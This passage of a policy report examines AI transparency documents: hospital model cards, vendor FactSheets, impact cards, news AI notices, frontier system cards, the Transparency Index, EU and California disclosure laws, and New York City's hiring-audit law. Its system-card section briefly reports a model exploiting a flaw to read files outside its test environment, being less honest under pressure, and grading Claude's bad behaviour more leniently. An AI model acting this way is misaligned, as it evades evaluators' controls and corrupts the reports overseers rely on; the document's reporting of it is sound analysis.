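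Low use by clinicians is a good reason to stop designing the cards for the bedside. ONC could have moved them to the point of purchase and shortened them to the items committees need. Bonta suggested something similar, asking ONC to revise the cards if some providers found them hard to use. The evidence ONC cited supports revising the cards better than it supports abolishing them.

### What the change saves and what hospitals lose

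ONC estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but this covers all the removed and revised criteria, many of which have nothing to do with AI. How much of the saving comes from dropping the model cards is unknown. The estimate is also a total for all future years. Pennic gives the annual saving as $108.1 million from 2027 onwards, with future savings discounted at 7% a year. Dividing $108.1 million by 0.07 gives about $1.54 billion, which matches ONC's estimate apart from rounding.

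Developers receive most of these savings directly. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues that hospitals and doctors will benefit too, because lower barriers will bring in more competitors and give buyers more choice. That is possible, but buyers with more products to choose from also have a greater need for comparable information about them. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule and was pleased that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations.

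Hospitals can still ask for the information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to demand them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody on staff who knows what to ask. Under HTI-1, a developer wrote one card that every customer could use, so the small hospital got the same information as the large one.

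Hospitals will also need their own records of how the tools perform, as they would have even with the cards. In Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatments in advance, for example, the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Nonalgorithmic reports that the reviewers reversed more than half of the cases the software had not approved, a figure no developer could have put on a card before the trial began.

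Developers have already written cards for the tools they supply, and some may keep providing them because customers ask. But after December 28, no certification rule will require developers to update them, so an old card may describe a version of the sepsis alert that the hospital no longer runs.

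## Vendor fact sheets and impact cards for public officials and citizens

Without the federal model cards, American hospitals will have to question vendors themselves. Many American cities and counties already do this with a shared form, the AI FactSheet. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies that share AI purchasing documents, wrote the form's 23 open-ended questions. (The coalition is separate from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute also known as GovAI.) More than 300 public bodies use the form. Their officials read the answers on behalf of residents but often lack the technical training to judge them.

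### What vendors tell public buyers

The form covers a product's purpose, training data, performance and oversight, and vendors answer in their own words. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. It mainly checks that the forms are complete and leaves each agency to judge the quality of the answers.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how well vendor fact sheets work. They collected 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers independently scored the answers on the forms from 1 (minimal) to 3 (substantive), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, and then discussed disagreements.

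Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for. On this, 16 of the 39 forms got the top score, with clear descriptions of tools that help process permits, for example, or detect urban blight. The answers were much weaker on the subjects that matter most for judging whether a product works:

- **Training data.** Twenty-two forms got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images". Another ten forms named a type of data, such as past permit files from municipalities, but rarely said which places or people the data covered.
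- **Performance.** Twenty-one forms contained no results at all. Eighteen of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a figure. None of the vendors that did give results had used a publicly available test set, so buyers could not easily compare products.

Even a specific figure can be hard to use. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". Suppose a city is considering a chatbot with that score, which the vendor tested on 1,000 questions. The chatbot got 784 right out of 800 on simple matters such as opening hours, and 116 right out of 200 on benefits. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but it got 42% of the benefits questions wrong. An official who wants the chatbot for the benefits office needs the results for each topic and some idea of who wrote the questions.

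An official can tell from a typical FactSheet whether a product is meant for the job she has in mind, but she usually can't tell how often it makes mistakes, whether the vendor tested it on people like her city's residents, or which of two products is better. Agencies often rely instead on general certificates of good organisational practice, but no comparable certificate exists for a model's bias or its fitness for a particular use.

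Experts in AI governance gave the scores, because Kuehnert and colleagues thought procurement staff might lack the knowledge to assess the claims. The scores therefore show how much information the forms contain, not how much of it an official would understand. Plainer writing would not help with most of these answers, because the facts are missing. Disclosure may be worse among other vendors, since those in the study had chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme.

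### Why the answers are vague

Many vendors treat the FactSheet as advertising, which makes sense when it sits in a public registry where buyers look for products. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Another answered the performance question by saying its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%. That figure is useful to a busy department, but it doesn't show whether the reports were accurate.

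Some officials want this kind of answer. One told the researchers she did not care how the program worked, only how it solved the problem. Another said she was always thinking about training data because of the risks to women and people of color. The same 23 answers have to serve these two officials and the vendor's sales team.

Vendors also worry that anything they write to a government may become public under records laws and reach a competitor. This fear is reasonable, because businesses file many of the records requests at some federal agencies. But it better explains why vendors withhold their methods than why they withhold error rates, which would be much less useful to a rival trying to copy the product.

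In other cases the vendor doesn't know the answer. Many build their products on a large model from another company, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and have no access to its training data. Several people in the study suggested letting vendors pick common models from a list. An official could then look up the model developer's system card, and the vendor could concentrate on what it had added and tested itself.

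Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the FactSheet as the start of a conversation. An official who reads a vague answer about human review, for example, can ask who does the reviewing and what they check. For firmer evidence, the researchers suggest independent audits, small trials and tests that agencies run themselves. They advise the coalition not to certify a product's quality based on its FactSheet alone, and suggest it help governments share their experiences as buyers.

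This is sensible advice, but it shifts the burden of finding out from the vendor to the buyer, which is hardest on small towns and small hospitals. Sharing trial results would help them most. More specific questions would probably help too. "How many cases did you test, who chose them, and how many did the product get wrong?" is harder to answer with a slogan than an open question about performance. Kuehnert and colleagues did not test a different form, so nobody yet knows how many vendors would leave such a question blank.

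### A one-page card, tested on 235 people

When the information exists, a better format can make a large difference. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a one-page summary of an AI system's risks and benefits and tested it against a full report. The card gives the system's purpose, its risk category under the EU's AI Act, its benefits and risks, and what the operator does about those risks. It also describes the data the system collects and how accurate its models are, and ends with contact details for complaints.

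Twelve people in three focus groups helped shape the impact card. Each group mixed developers, compliance experts and ordinary people, who listed what they wanted to know and sketched their own cards. They asked for plain language, a way to report problems and a quick indication of how safe the system is. Only four of the 12 took part as ordinary people, and the researchers found the first participants through their employer's mailing list, so the groups were more useful for ideas than for representing the public.

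The test itself was much larger, with 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public selected to match the US population by age, sex and race. It used two invented supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads licence plates in the car park. Each person wrote an email about each system, using the card for one and the report for the other. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee for or against the system. Members of the public wrote to the operator, either to thank it or to ask it to remove the system.

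Two of the researchers then scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. A vague email that could apply to any AI system got a 1, and one that made a clear recommendation and supported it with varied arguments about the particular system got a 5.

| | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with the report | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
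| Average score with the card | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Average time with the report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Average time with the card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card than with the report. Members of the public who used the card even scored higher than compliance experts who used the report. The difference in email quality between the card and the report is very unlikely to be due to chance.

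The public liked the card the most but gained the least from it. Its average score rose by 1.01 points, compared with 1.36 for developers and 1.28 for compliance experts. The gap between compliance experts and the public grew from 0.40 to 0.67 points. The researchers do not report whether that change is statistically significant, and the public had a slightly different task. Still, the pattern is similar to that for AI summaries of earnings calls, which also helped sophisticated readers most.

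Because the systems in the experiment were invented, nobody had to check whether the cards were true. A company could use the same clear layout to understate a risk, and the clarity might make readers more likely to believe it. Researchers could test this by putting a false figure in some cards, or leaving a figure out, and counting how many people notice.

The scoring may also have favoured the card, because an email did well if it covered risks, data, benefits and mitigations, and the card has a separate block for each. Someone could score highly by taking one point from each block, with little understanding of how the points fit together. There was also no right answer about whether to adopt the system, so the scores reflect the quality of people's arguments rather than their decisions.

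Participants were also paid to read the card, whereas a shopper at a real checkout has a queue behind her.

Bogucka and colleagues do not want cards to replace full reports, and some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision. In an earlier study they cite, non-experts understood a short model card better than a long one, but the short version made them trust the AI slightly less.

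### What lawyers and campaigners wanted to know

A well-designed card can still leave out what its readers need to know. In *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) asked 19 people who work on AI policy what they thought of documents such as Google's model cards and Microsoft's Transparency Notes. Six worked in law or regulation and 13 in civil society, mostly in the United States. Each chose a real example and talked through it. People in these jobs are the most likely to read such documents on the public's behalf. The participants saw four barriers to using the documents to protect people.

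One criticism was that the documents put the people affected by AI second. They describe a model's data and accuracy, but the harm usually depends on how people use the model. A researcher reviewing a model card for face recognition noted that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". A lower error rate may even be worse for someone who objects to face recognition at a protest.

Participants also suspected companies of publishing documents mainly for their more presentable models. A company's lawyers have good reason not to publish a list of known harms, so the models that most need outside scrutiny may have no public document. Campaigners could spend months studying the published documents without learning that these other models exist.

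They thought that governments and companies relied too much on transparency, partly because it is the demand that offends the fewest people. One attorney thought the limitations Microsoft listed for its text sentiment tool were so serious that a warning was not enough, since the company was still selling the product. Ben-Shahar and Schneider similarly complain that disclosure laws can take the place of a rule that would do more.

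Finally, some documents seemed to shift responsibility to the reader. A Transparency Note that stresses the choices a customer can make may leave the customer with the blame when something goes wrong.

Better wording could fix part of the first problem and perhaps some of the last, but it would not fix unpublished documents or products that should not be on sale. Kawakami and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how often these problems occur. They worked at Microsoft at the time, and some people refused to take part in research funded by a technology company, so the harshest critics may be missing. The interviews date from 2023, and companies have changed their documents since.

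### AI notices in the news

Journalists who use AI face a smaller version of the same design problem when they decide what to tell readers about it. Professional guidelines often recommend disclosing details such as what the AI did, who checked the article and where to report errors. This openness is expected to make readers trust the newsroom more.

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested this on 40 people. Everyone first read four articles with no notice. Then one group read articles with a one-line notice about AI, and the other read articles with a detailed one. The researchers had told participants to read the notice, but six of the 40 later said they had missed or skipped it at least once. The results cover the other 34.

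| | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Trust in political articles hardly changed. The overall fall in subscriptions was not quite statistically significant, but the fall for articles written largely by AI was. These results are preliminary because the study had few participants, mostly young adults from around one research institute.

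They still show a mismatch between the notices newsrooms write and what readers want. In *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026), Prajod argues that newsrooms follow their own idea of responsible conduct without finding out what readers need. About two-thirds of readers preferred the detailed notice, even though it was associated with lower trust. But many wanted to choose when to read the details, for instance by clicking an information button. Others proposed a bar showing how much of the work AI had done, a single policy for the whole outlet, or a label for articles made without AI. None of these designs has yet had a test like the one above.

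The loss of trust, which Prajod treats as a failure, is one for a newspaper that wants subscribers but not necessarily for readers. If AI drafted most of an article, a reader who becomes more careful and checks the source may be responding sensibly. A notice should help people trust reliable articles more and unreliable ones less. This experiment did not vary how reliable the articles were, so it could not test this. Because the goal is well-placed trust, neither a reader's preference nor her level of trust is a good test of whether a document works.

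### What a legibility standard would specify

Most guidance on AI documents tells authors to write clearly. A legibility standard would instead set a test that a document can fail. It would need four parts, shown here for an invented case in which a city is choosing a chatbot for its benefits office:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| A named reader | A city purchasing officer with no training in AI |
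| A task | Use two vendors' FactSheets to decide which chatbot makes fewer mistakes about benefits, and name one important fact that a vendor has left out |
| A pass rate | At least 80% of officers complete the task correctly within 15 minutes |
| A retest after changes | The vendor repeats the test when it rewrites the document or sells the chatbot for a new purpose |

Asking for missing facts matters because readers can overlook gaps in a FactSheet as easily as in a fracking form. For example, an officer can understand the phrase "high accuracy" and move on without noticing what it leaves out.

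Each group of readers needs its own pass rate. In the card experiment, a single average would have hidden how far the public scored below the compliance experts. Twenty readers are enough to expose a bad document, but too few to show that a decent one meets the standard. If 16 out of 20 officers pass, the true rate among all officers could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. If 160 out of 200 pass, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%.

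Readers need to be retested only when the page's wording or layout changes, or when the decision it informs changes. If a software update affects only the chatbot's error rate, somebody should retest the chatbot and update the number on the page.

Vendors' documents should be checked for accuracy as well as legibility. Otherwise a vendor could meet the standard with a clear and persuasive falsehood.

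### How close existing standards come

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to describe the algorithms they use, has the first part and some of the second. Its two tiers came out of research with the public. According to the UK government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021), tier 1 gives basic information for non-experts, and tier 2 gives more detail for campaign groups, academics and the media. The standard therefore names its readers more clearly than the FactSheet does. During the pilot, people had to request tier 2, but departments now publish both tiers online. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 published records.

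The standard doesn't require a department to show that members of the public can use tier 1. *Working in the open*, a progress report from the Government Digital Service, which runs the standard, describes a March 2026 evaluation of how well the records increase public understanding and trust, but gives no results. It describes the method as an analysis of published records, which cannot by itself show what readers understood.

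The rules for keeping records current are also weak. Departments must update a record after a substantive change, but they decide what counts as substantive. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found no outside check on the records, no deadline for updates and no formal penalty for ignoring the rules.

Pi and colleagues give the example of a tool from two English police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, meant to help officers judge the risk of further domestic abuse. In the record, published in 2022, the forces list 46 risk factors and promise an impact assessment before they start using the tool. By 2025 nobody had added the assessment or updated the plans. Pi and colleagues learned from an Amnesty International report that the forces had put the tool on hold, so a resident who fully understood the record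 would still have been wrong about what the police were doing.

Governments can set a deadline for reporting changes. China requires companies to report changes to their registered algorithms within ten working days, although the public sees only a short summary of each algorithm.

Other recent standards also lack a reader test. The Dutch national standard for algorithm records is meant to help citizens "critically monitor and question the government", which specifies a reader and a very broad task. But *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) raises the concern that even the most developed standards of this kind remain voluntary. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting a standard for documenting AI systems and data. Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026), an account of a meeting between the agency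 and companies that use AI, calls for plain language, worked examples and separate versions for fields such as finance and health care. It also calls for trials outside the technology industry before the standard is final.

None of these standards appears to set a pass rate or require a retest with readers. Testing could start at little cost in NIST's trials. Participating companies could give the draft documents to the staff who will have to use them, ask them to make a real purchasing decision, and count how many get it right.

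## Public documents on the most capable AI models

Vendors who fill in a FactSheet often can't describe the training data, because they built their product on another company's model. The developers of those models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, publish much longer documents that anyone can download. An official who opens one will find hundreds of pages of test results but still very little about training data.

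### From a two-page card to a 200-page report

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a record of one or two pages. One of their examples was a tool that detects whether a person in a photo is smiling. A page is enough to explain such a tool's purpose and give its error rates for men and women, young and old.

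Documenting a chatbot that writes software, answers medical questions and operates a computer takes more space. OpenAI attached a system card to its report on GPT-4 in March 2023. System cards have grown since then, as models became able to do more and companies promised to test for severe dangers and publish the results. Anthropic's card for the models it released in June 2026 was 319 pages long, according to a newsletter writer's review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

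### Inside one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1 and is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to the same model. Fable is the public version, with extra safeguards against dangerous requests in fields such as biology and hacking. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for organisations Anthropic has vetted.

| Part | Pages | Subject |
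|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | The main findings |
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | Whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, act against its developer in high-stakes work, or greatly speed up AI research |
| Hacking | 14 | How well it finds and exploits software flaws, and how well the safeguards work |
| Harmful requests | 18 | Child safety, suicide, eating disorders, political bias and elections |
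| Acting on a computer | 13 | Misuse of the model as an agent, and hidden instructions that hijack it |
| Alignment | 49 | Whether it misleads users, breaks rules or helps people do harm |
| Model welfare | 27 | How the model appears to regard its own situation |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, science, office work, health care and languages |

The card's description of training takes up less than a page. Anthropic used public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but the card does not name the datasets.

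At two minutes a page, the whole document would take about seven hours to read. A parent who wants to know how the model treats children or people in crisis needs to read only about six pages, but has to know they are under "Safeguards and harmlessness". The summary is short enough for anyone to read, but it uses terms such as "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test) without explaining them.

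The card discloses that the model exploited a flaw to read files outside its test environment, and that it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic raised this rating from "very low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. A newcomer who doesn't know about the earlier rating may find "low" reassuring.

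### How to read a score of 0.57

The card gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge covering 41 topics. Many readers would assume that the model got 57% of the questions right. But the score is

(right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

and a question the model declines to answer counts as zero. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and a model that declined every question would score 0. Three very different models could each score 0.57 on 100 questions:

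| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 57 | 0 | 43 | 0% |
| Moderate | 67 | 10 | 23 | 13% |
| Bold | 78 | 21 | 1 | 21% |

Someone who can check every answer might prefer the bold model because it gets more questions right, but a person asking about a medicine with nobody to consult would be safer with the cautious one. The net score cannot distinguish the two models, so the reader also needs the card's second chart, which shows the shares of right, wrong and declined answers.

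Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5, though the difference was within the margin of error. A reader who looks only at the score could miss that the new model declined fewer questions and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. This matters to users who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The score also doesn't measure how often the model is wrong in everyday use, because the test didn't allow web search, which many people now use with their chatbots.

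The scores from the card's behavioural audit are even easier to misread. One AI model put Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and another scored each session for several dozen kinds of behaviour, most of which had nothing to do with that session. A conversation about personal finance, for example, got a score for political propaganda. If 41 of the sessions involved a request for help with a biological weapon, and Mythos 5.1 gave the worst possible response every time, its average score for that behaviour would rise by only about 0.1 on the ten-point scale.

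Anthropic therefore warns that these scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Many of the charts have scales that stop well below ten, which makes small scores and small differences look larger.

### What users, builders and policymakers want

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 400 people in several parts of the world between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 end users of generative AI, 94 builders who develop it or add it to products, and 56 policymakers who work on AI rules or advise on them. The researchers also held a focus group with 20 of the end users.

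Participants rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations, privacy information and independent audits, from 1 to 5. They then said whether an AI tool they used offered each one. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage who said the feature was available, counting only those who answered yes or no. A feature with an average rating of 4.6, for example, would score 90 for importance. If half said their tool had it, the gap would be 40 points.

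| | End users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance of the features (0 to 100) | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average share saying a feature was available | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Said current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Knew of system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Knew of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |

All three groups considered transparency about equally important, but end users were much less likely to say they had it. End users who knew about the documents also found them less useful. Those aware of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders.

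The groups also had different priorities. End users cared most about whether they could trust an answer and rated citations higher than the other groups did. Builders were more likely than end users to want to understand how a system works. Policymakers put more weight on training data, effects on society, independent audits and knowing when AI had produced something.

End users' priorities also changed with the task. In a low-stakes example, 12% put information about a tool's limits among their three most useful features, compared with 44% in an example about a health question.

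The largest gap for end users, 55 points, was for a sign of how confident the system is in its answer. A system card can't provide this, however clearly its developer writes it. It can report how often a model was wrong across thousands of test questions, but a person with a health question wants to know whether the answer on her screen is right, and she needs a source or a warning beside it. A card is more useful to a builder choosing between two models, because she has to compare their average performance.

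These results show what people believed was available, which may differ from what their tools offered. Two people using the same chatbot could answer differently if only one had found the privacy settings. Smith and colleagues see the gaps as a sign that builders have more power over what companies produce. That may be right, but builders' experience in finding and reading technical information would produce much the same pattern.

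Probably fewer than 29% of the general public are aware of system cards. The end users in the survey had to use generative AI in their main role, and most came from an online research panel. The researchers recruited policymakers mainly through personal contacts, so that group may be unusually well informed too.

### What the Transparency Index counts

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. The index has 100 indicators, and a company gets a point for each one on which it discloses enough information. Thirty-four cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its tests, and 36 cover how people use it and the policies that apply to them.

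Even specialists need a lot of time and effort to process these disclosures. Most of the companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. The project took a year. AI agents helped with the search, but people had to review everything the agents found.

The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Companies said least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy.

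No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. A model trained on the test questions can score well by recalling the answers, and without this disclosure an outsider often can't tell how much of a high score reflects memory.

Some of the fall since 2024 may come from changes to the index, because the researchers rewrote many indicators and added new companies. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

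A high score means that a company has released a lot of information, but doesn't show that anyone has used it. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much computing power it used in the final training run. A company can earn the point with a figure on page 180 of a technical report, even if no customer would find or understand it. The 2023 and 2024 editions covered whether laypeople could understand a company's description of risks, but the 2025 list has no such indicator.

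The total also gives every indicator the same weight, so a company's organisation chart counts as much as its policy on keeping and deleting users' data. Someone worried about the privacy of her conversations would learn more from the company's answer about user data than from its total score.

Wan and colleagues report that policymakers drew on the index's 2023 edition for the EU AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, and that companies set up internal processes to respond to the 2024 edition. A future edition could add a reader test like the one suggested for FactSheets, in which ordinary users try to find out whether each company trains on their chats and how to report a harmful answer.

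### Who receives what by law

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 now require some of the disclosures that developers used to make by choice. The EU Act's requirements for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing them with fines. SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

| Recipient | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
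|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Technical documentation when the AI Office, part of the Commission, asks for it; reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models | Reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from the developer's own internal use of its models |
| Companies building on the model | Information about what it can and cannot do | No separate document |
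| The public | A summary of the training data | A safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model |

Under the European approach, developers give the most sensitive details to officials, who must keep them confidential. For the public summary, developers fill in an official template with their main datasets and the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content they collected. The summary is most useful to copyright holders. A newspaper can look for its own domain, although a small publisher that isn't on the list can't conclude that the developer didn't collect its articles. Readers can learn almost nothing from the summary about whether a chatbot's answers are reliable.

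California requires developers to tell the public more about safety. The main duties in its law, SB 53, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, broadly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Each transparency report must summarise those assessments and describe outside evaluators' role in them. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details but must explain what kind of information they removed and why. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

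These reports deal with catastrophes, so a developer can comply without publishing how often its chatbot gives wrong medical advice. Neither law requires developers to check that lay readers understand what they publish.

The EU AI Act and another California law, SB 942, also contain rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, about a third of policymakers considered this a priority, but only 13% to 15% of end users and builders did.

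It is too early to say whether the laws have made developers more open. The latest Transparency Index came out in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, scored slightly higher on the index, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. But companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

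Outsiders may also struggle to tell which models SB 53 covers. Coverage depends on training compute, which is one of the things companies are least likely to disclose.

### What developers have reason to keep secret

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave many test results but withheld the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training methods, citing competition and safety. Three years later, developers were withholding much the same information. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about Anthropic's June 2026 models, lists their size, design, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

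The competitive argument against publishing training methods is serious. The fracking records showed that companies study rivals' recipes and seem to gain from copying good ones. Experts could reuse a training method in the same way, so publishing it would put the developer that paid for the research at a competitive disadvantage.

Developers also have good security reasons for withholding some details. A full description of how a safeguard detects requests about biological weapons could help someone get around it. Even harmless test questions can lose their value once public, because later models may be trained on them.

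Legal risk is another motive. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. A developer that lists its datasets may be giving evidence to the next claimant. The risk to the company is real, but it is a weak argument for secrecy because authors have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a developer used their work.

However, much of what the public needs would be of little use to a rival, including the error rates missing from many FactSheets. A user may want to know how often a chatbot is wrong in Spanish, whether the company trains on her conversations, or which tasks she should not trust it with. Publishing a poor error rate might drive customers away, but disclosure is meant to have that effect, and losing customers this way is different from having a rival copy the product.

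Developers could publish results, limits and data policies in full, and give the sensitive details of training and safeguards only to regulators or vetted researchers. The EU AI Act takes roughly this approach to technical documentation, but it does not require developers to publish the everyday results that users need.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more than most do. Wan and colleagues infer that the wide spread of scores reflects how much each company prioritizes transparency. But IBM sells mainly to businesses and is not competing to build the most capable model, so it may also have less to lose from disclosure.

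A company that releases its model may not be open in other ways. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download the weights of their flagship models, yet they averaged only 30 on the index. Engineers at other companies can learn a great deal from the weights, but lay people can learn almost nothing.

### Who reads the cards for everyone else

Anthropic replaced the Fable 5.1 model after ten weeks, when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9. Two days later, Mowshowitz went through the new system card under 37 headings in an AI newsletter post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), focusing on what had changed.

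Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but wants the company to specify what result would have crossed it. A lay reader would probably not notice the omission. Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's decision that the model does not cross its threshold for speeding up AI research, citing an estimate by METR, an outside evaluation group.

Following it still requires some knowledge, though. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the same writer's review of the September card, aims to be broadly readable but assumes some familiarity with system cards. It suggests that confused readers ask a chatbot, possibly one of Anthropic's own. The card gives a small reason for caution about this, because Mythos 5.1 graded examples of bad behaviour more leniently when told that Claude had produced them, though only by about 0.1 points out of ten.

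Even this experienced reader skipped parts of the 319-page June card. New models come out every few months, so the cards pile up as quickly as Chris Consumer's disclosures.

Journalists reach more people but have less time. The Next Web published *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) on September 4, one day after OpenAI released the system card for GPT-6 Astra. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company expanded the card's discussion of limitations on September 9. OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model reliable in every setting. Anyone who relied on the early coverage would have missed that warning.

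Anthropic also corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the June models two days after publication, replacing the name Mythos with Fable in several charts. Change logs make such corrections easy to find, but only for people who go back to the document.

Campaign groups can do more with a specific promise than with a technical score. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign-style web page, grades OpenAI on its 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The agreement gave the company a year to add a director who served only on its nonprofit board, a promise that could be checked without any knowledge of machine learning. The page reports that OpenAI added the director about six weeks early, but calls this the bare minimum.

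The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires could be just as useful if developers make specific commitments in them. A campaigner can check whether a company let outsiders test each new model before release, but not whether it took a "rigorous approach" to safety.

Most of this reading concerns severe risks or company conduct. Ordinary users have no obvious equivalent of SkyTruth, the group that turned one fracking form into facts about one neighbourhood. A parents' group could summarise the six pages on children and people in crisis, and a patients' group could summarise the health results. Each would probably need an expert for a day or two, and would have to repeat the work for each new model.

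## New York City's hiring law: bias audits published for job applicants

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a yearly audit of some hiring software for racial and sex bias. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls the law the first of its kind in the world. Like a chatbot's system card, an audit reports averages. Job applicants are among the intended readers, but few can find an audit, and those who do still can't tell whether the software treated them fairly.

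### What employers must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank, sort or recommend people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. It covers early screening as well as the final choice, but only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a manager's. The law doesn't cover searching a database for people to invite to apply, because they aren't yet applicants.

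Before using a covered tool, an employer must make sure an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped build, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors, so employers and vendors choose their own.

The employer must then post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. A general statement on the careers page is enough. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation.

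### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Suppose an employer's software screens 1,000 applicants:

| | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 60 | 15% | 0.75 |
| Men | 600 | 120 | 20% | 1.00 |

The software selected women at three-quarters of the rate for men. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

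Under the four-fifths rule, a longstanding rule of thumb, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage, intentionally or not. The 0.75 above would therefore be grounds for an investigation, but it would not be enough to show that the employer broke the law. An employer can defend a low ratio by showing that the tool measures something the job requires, and an employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still lose a discrimination case.

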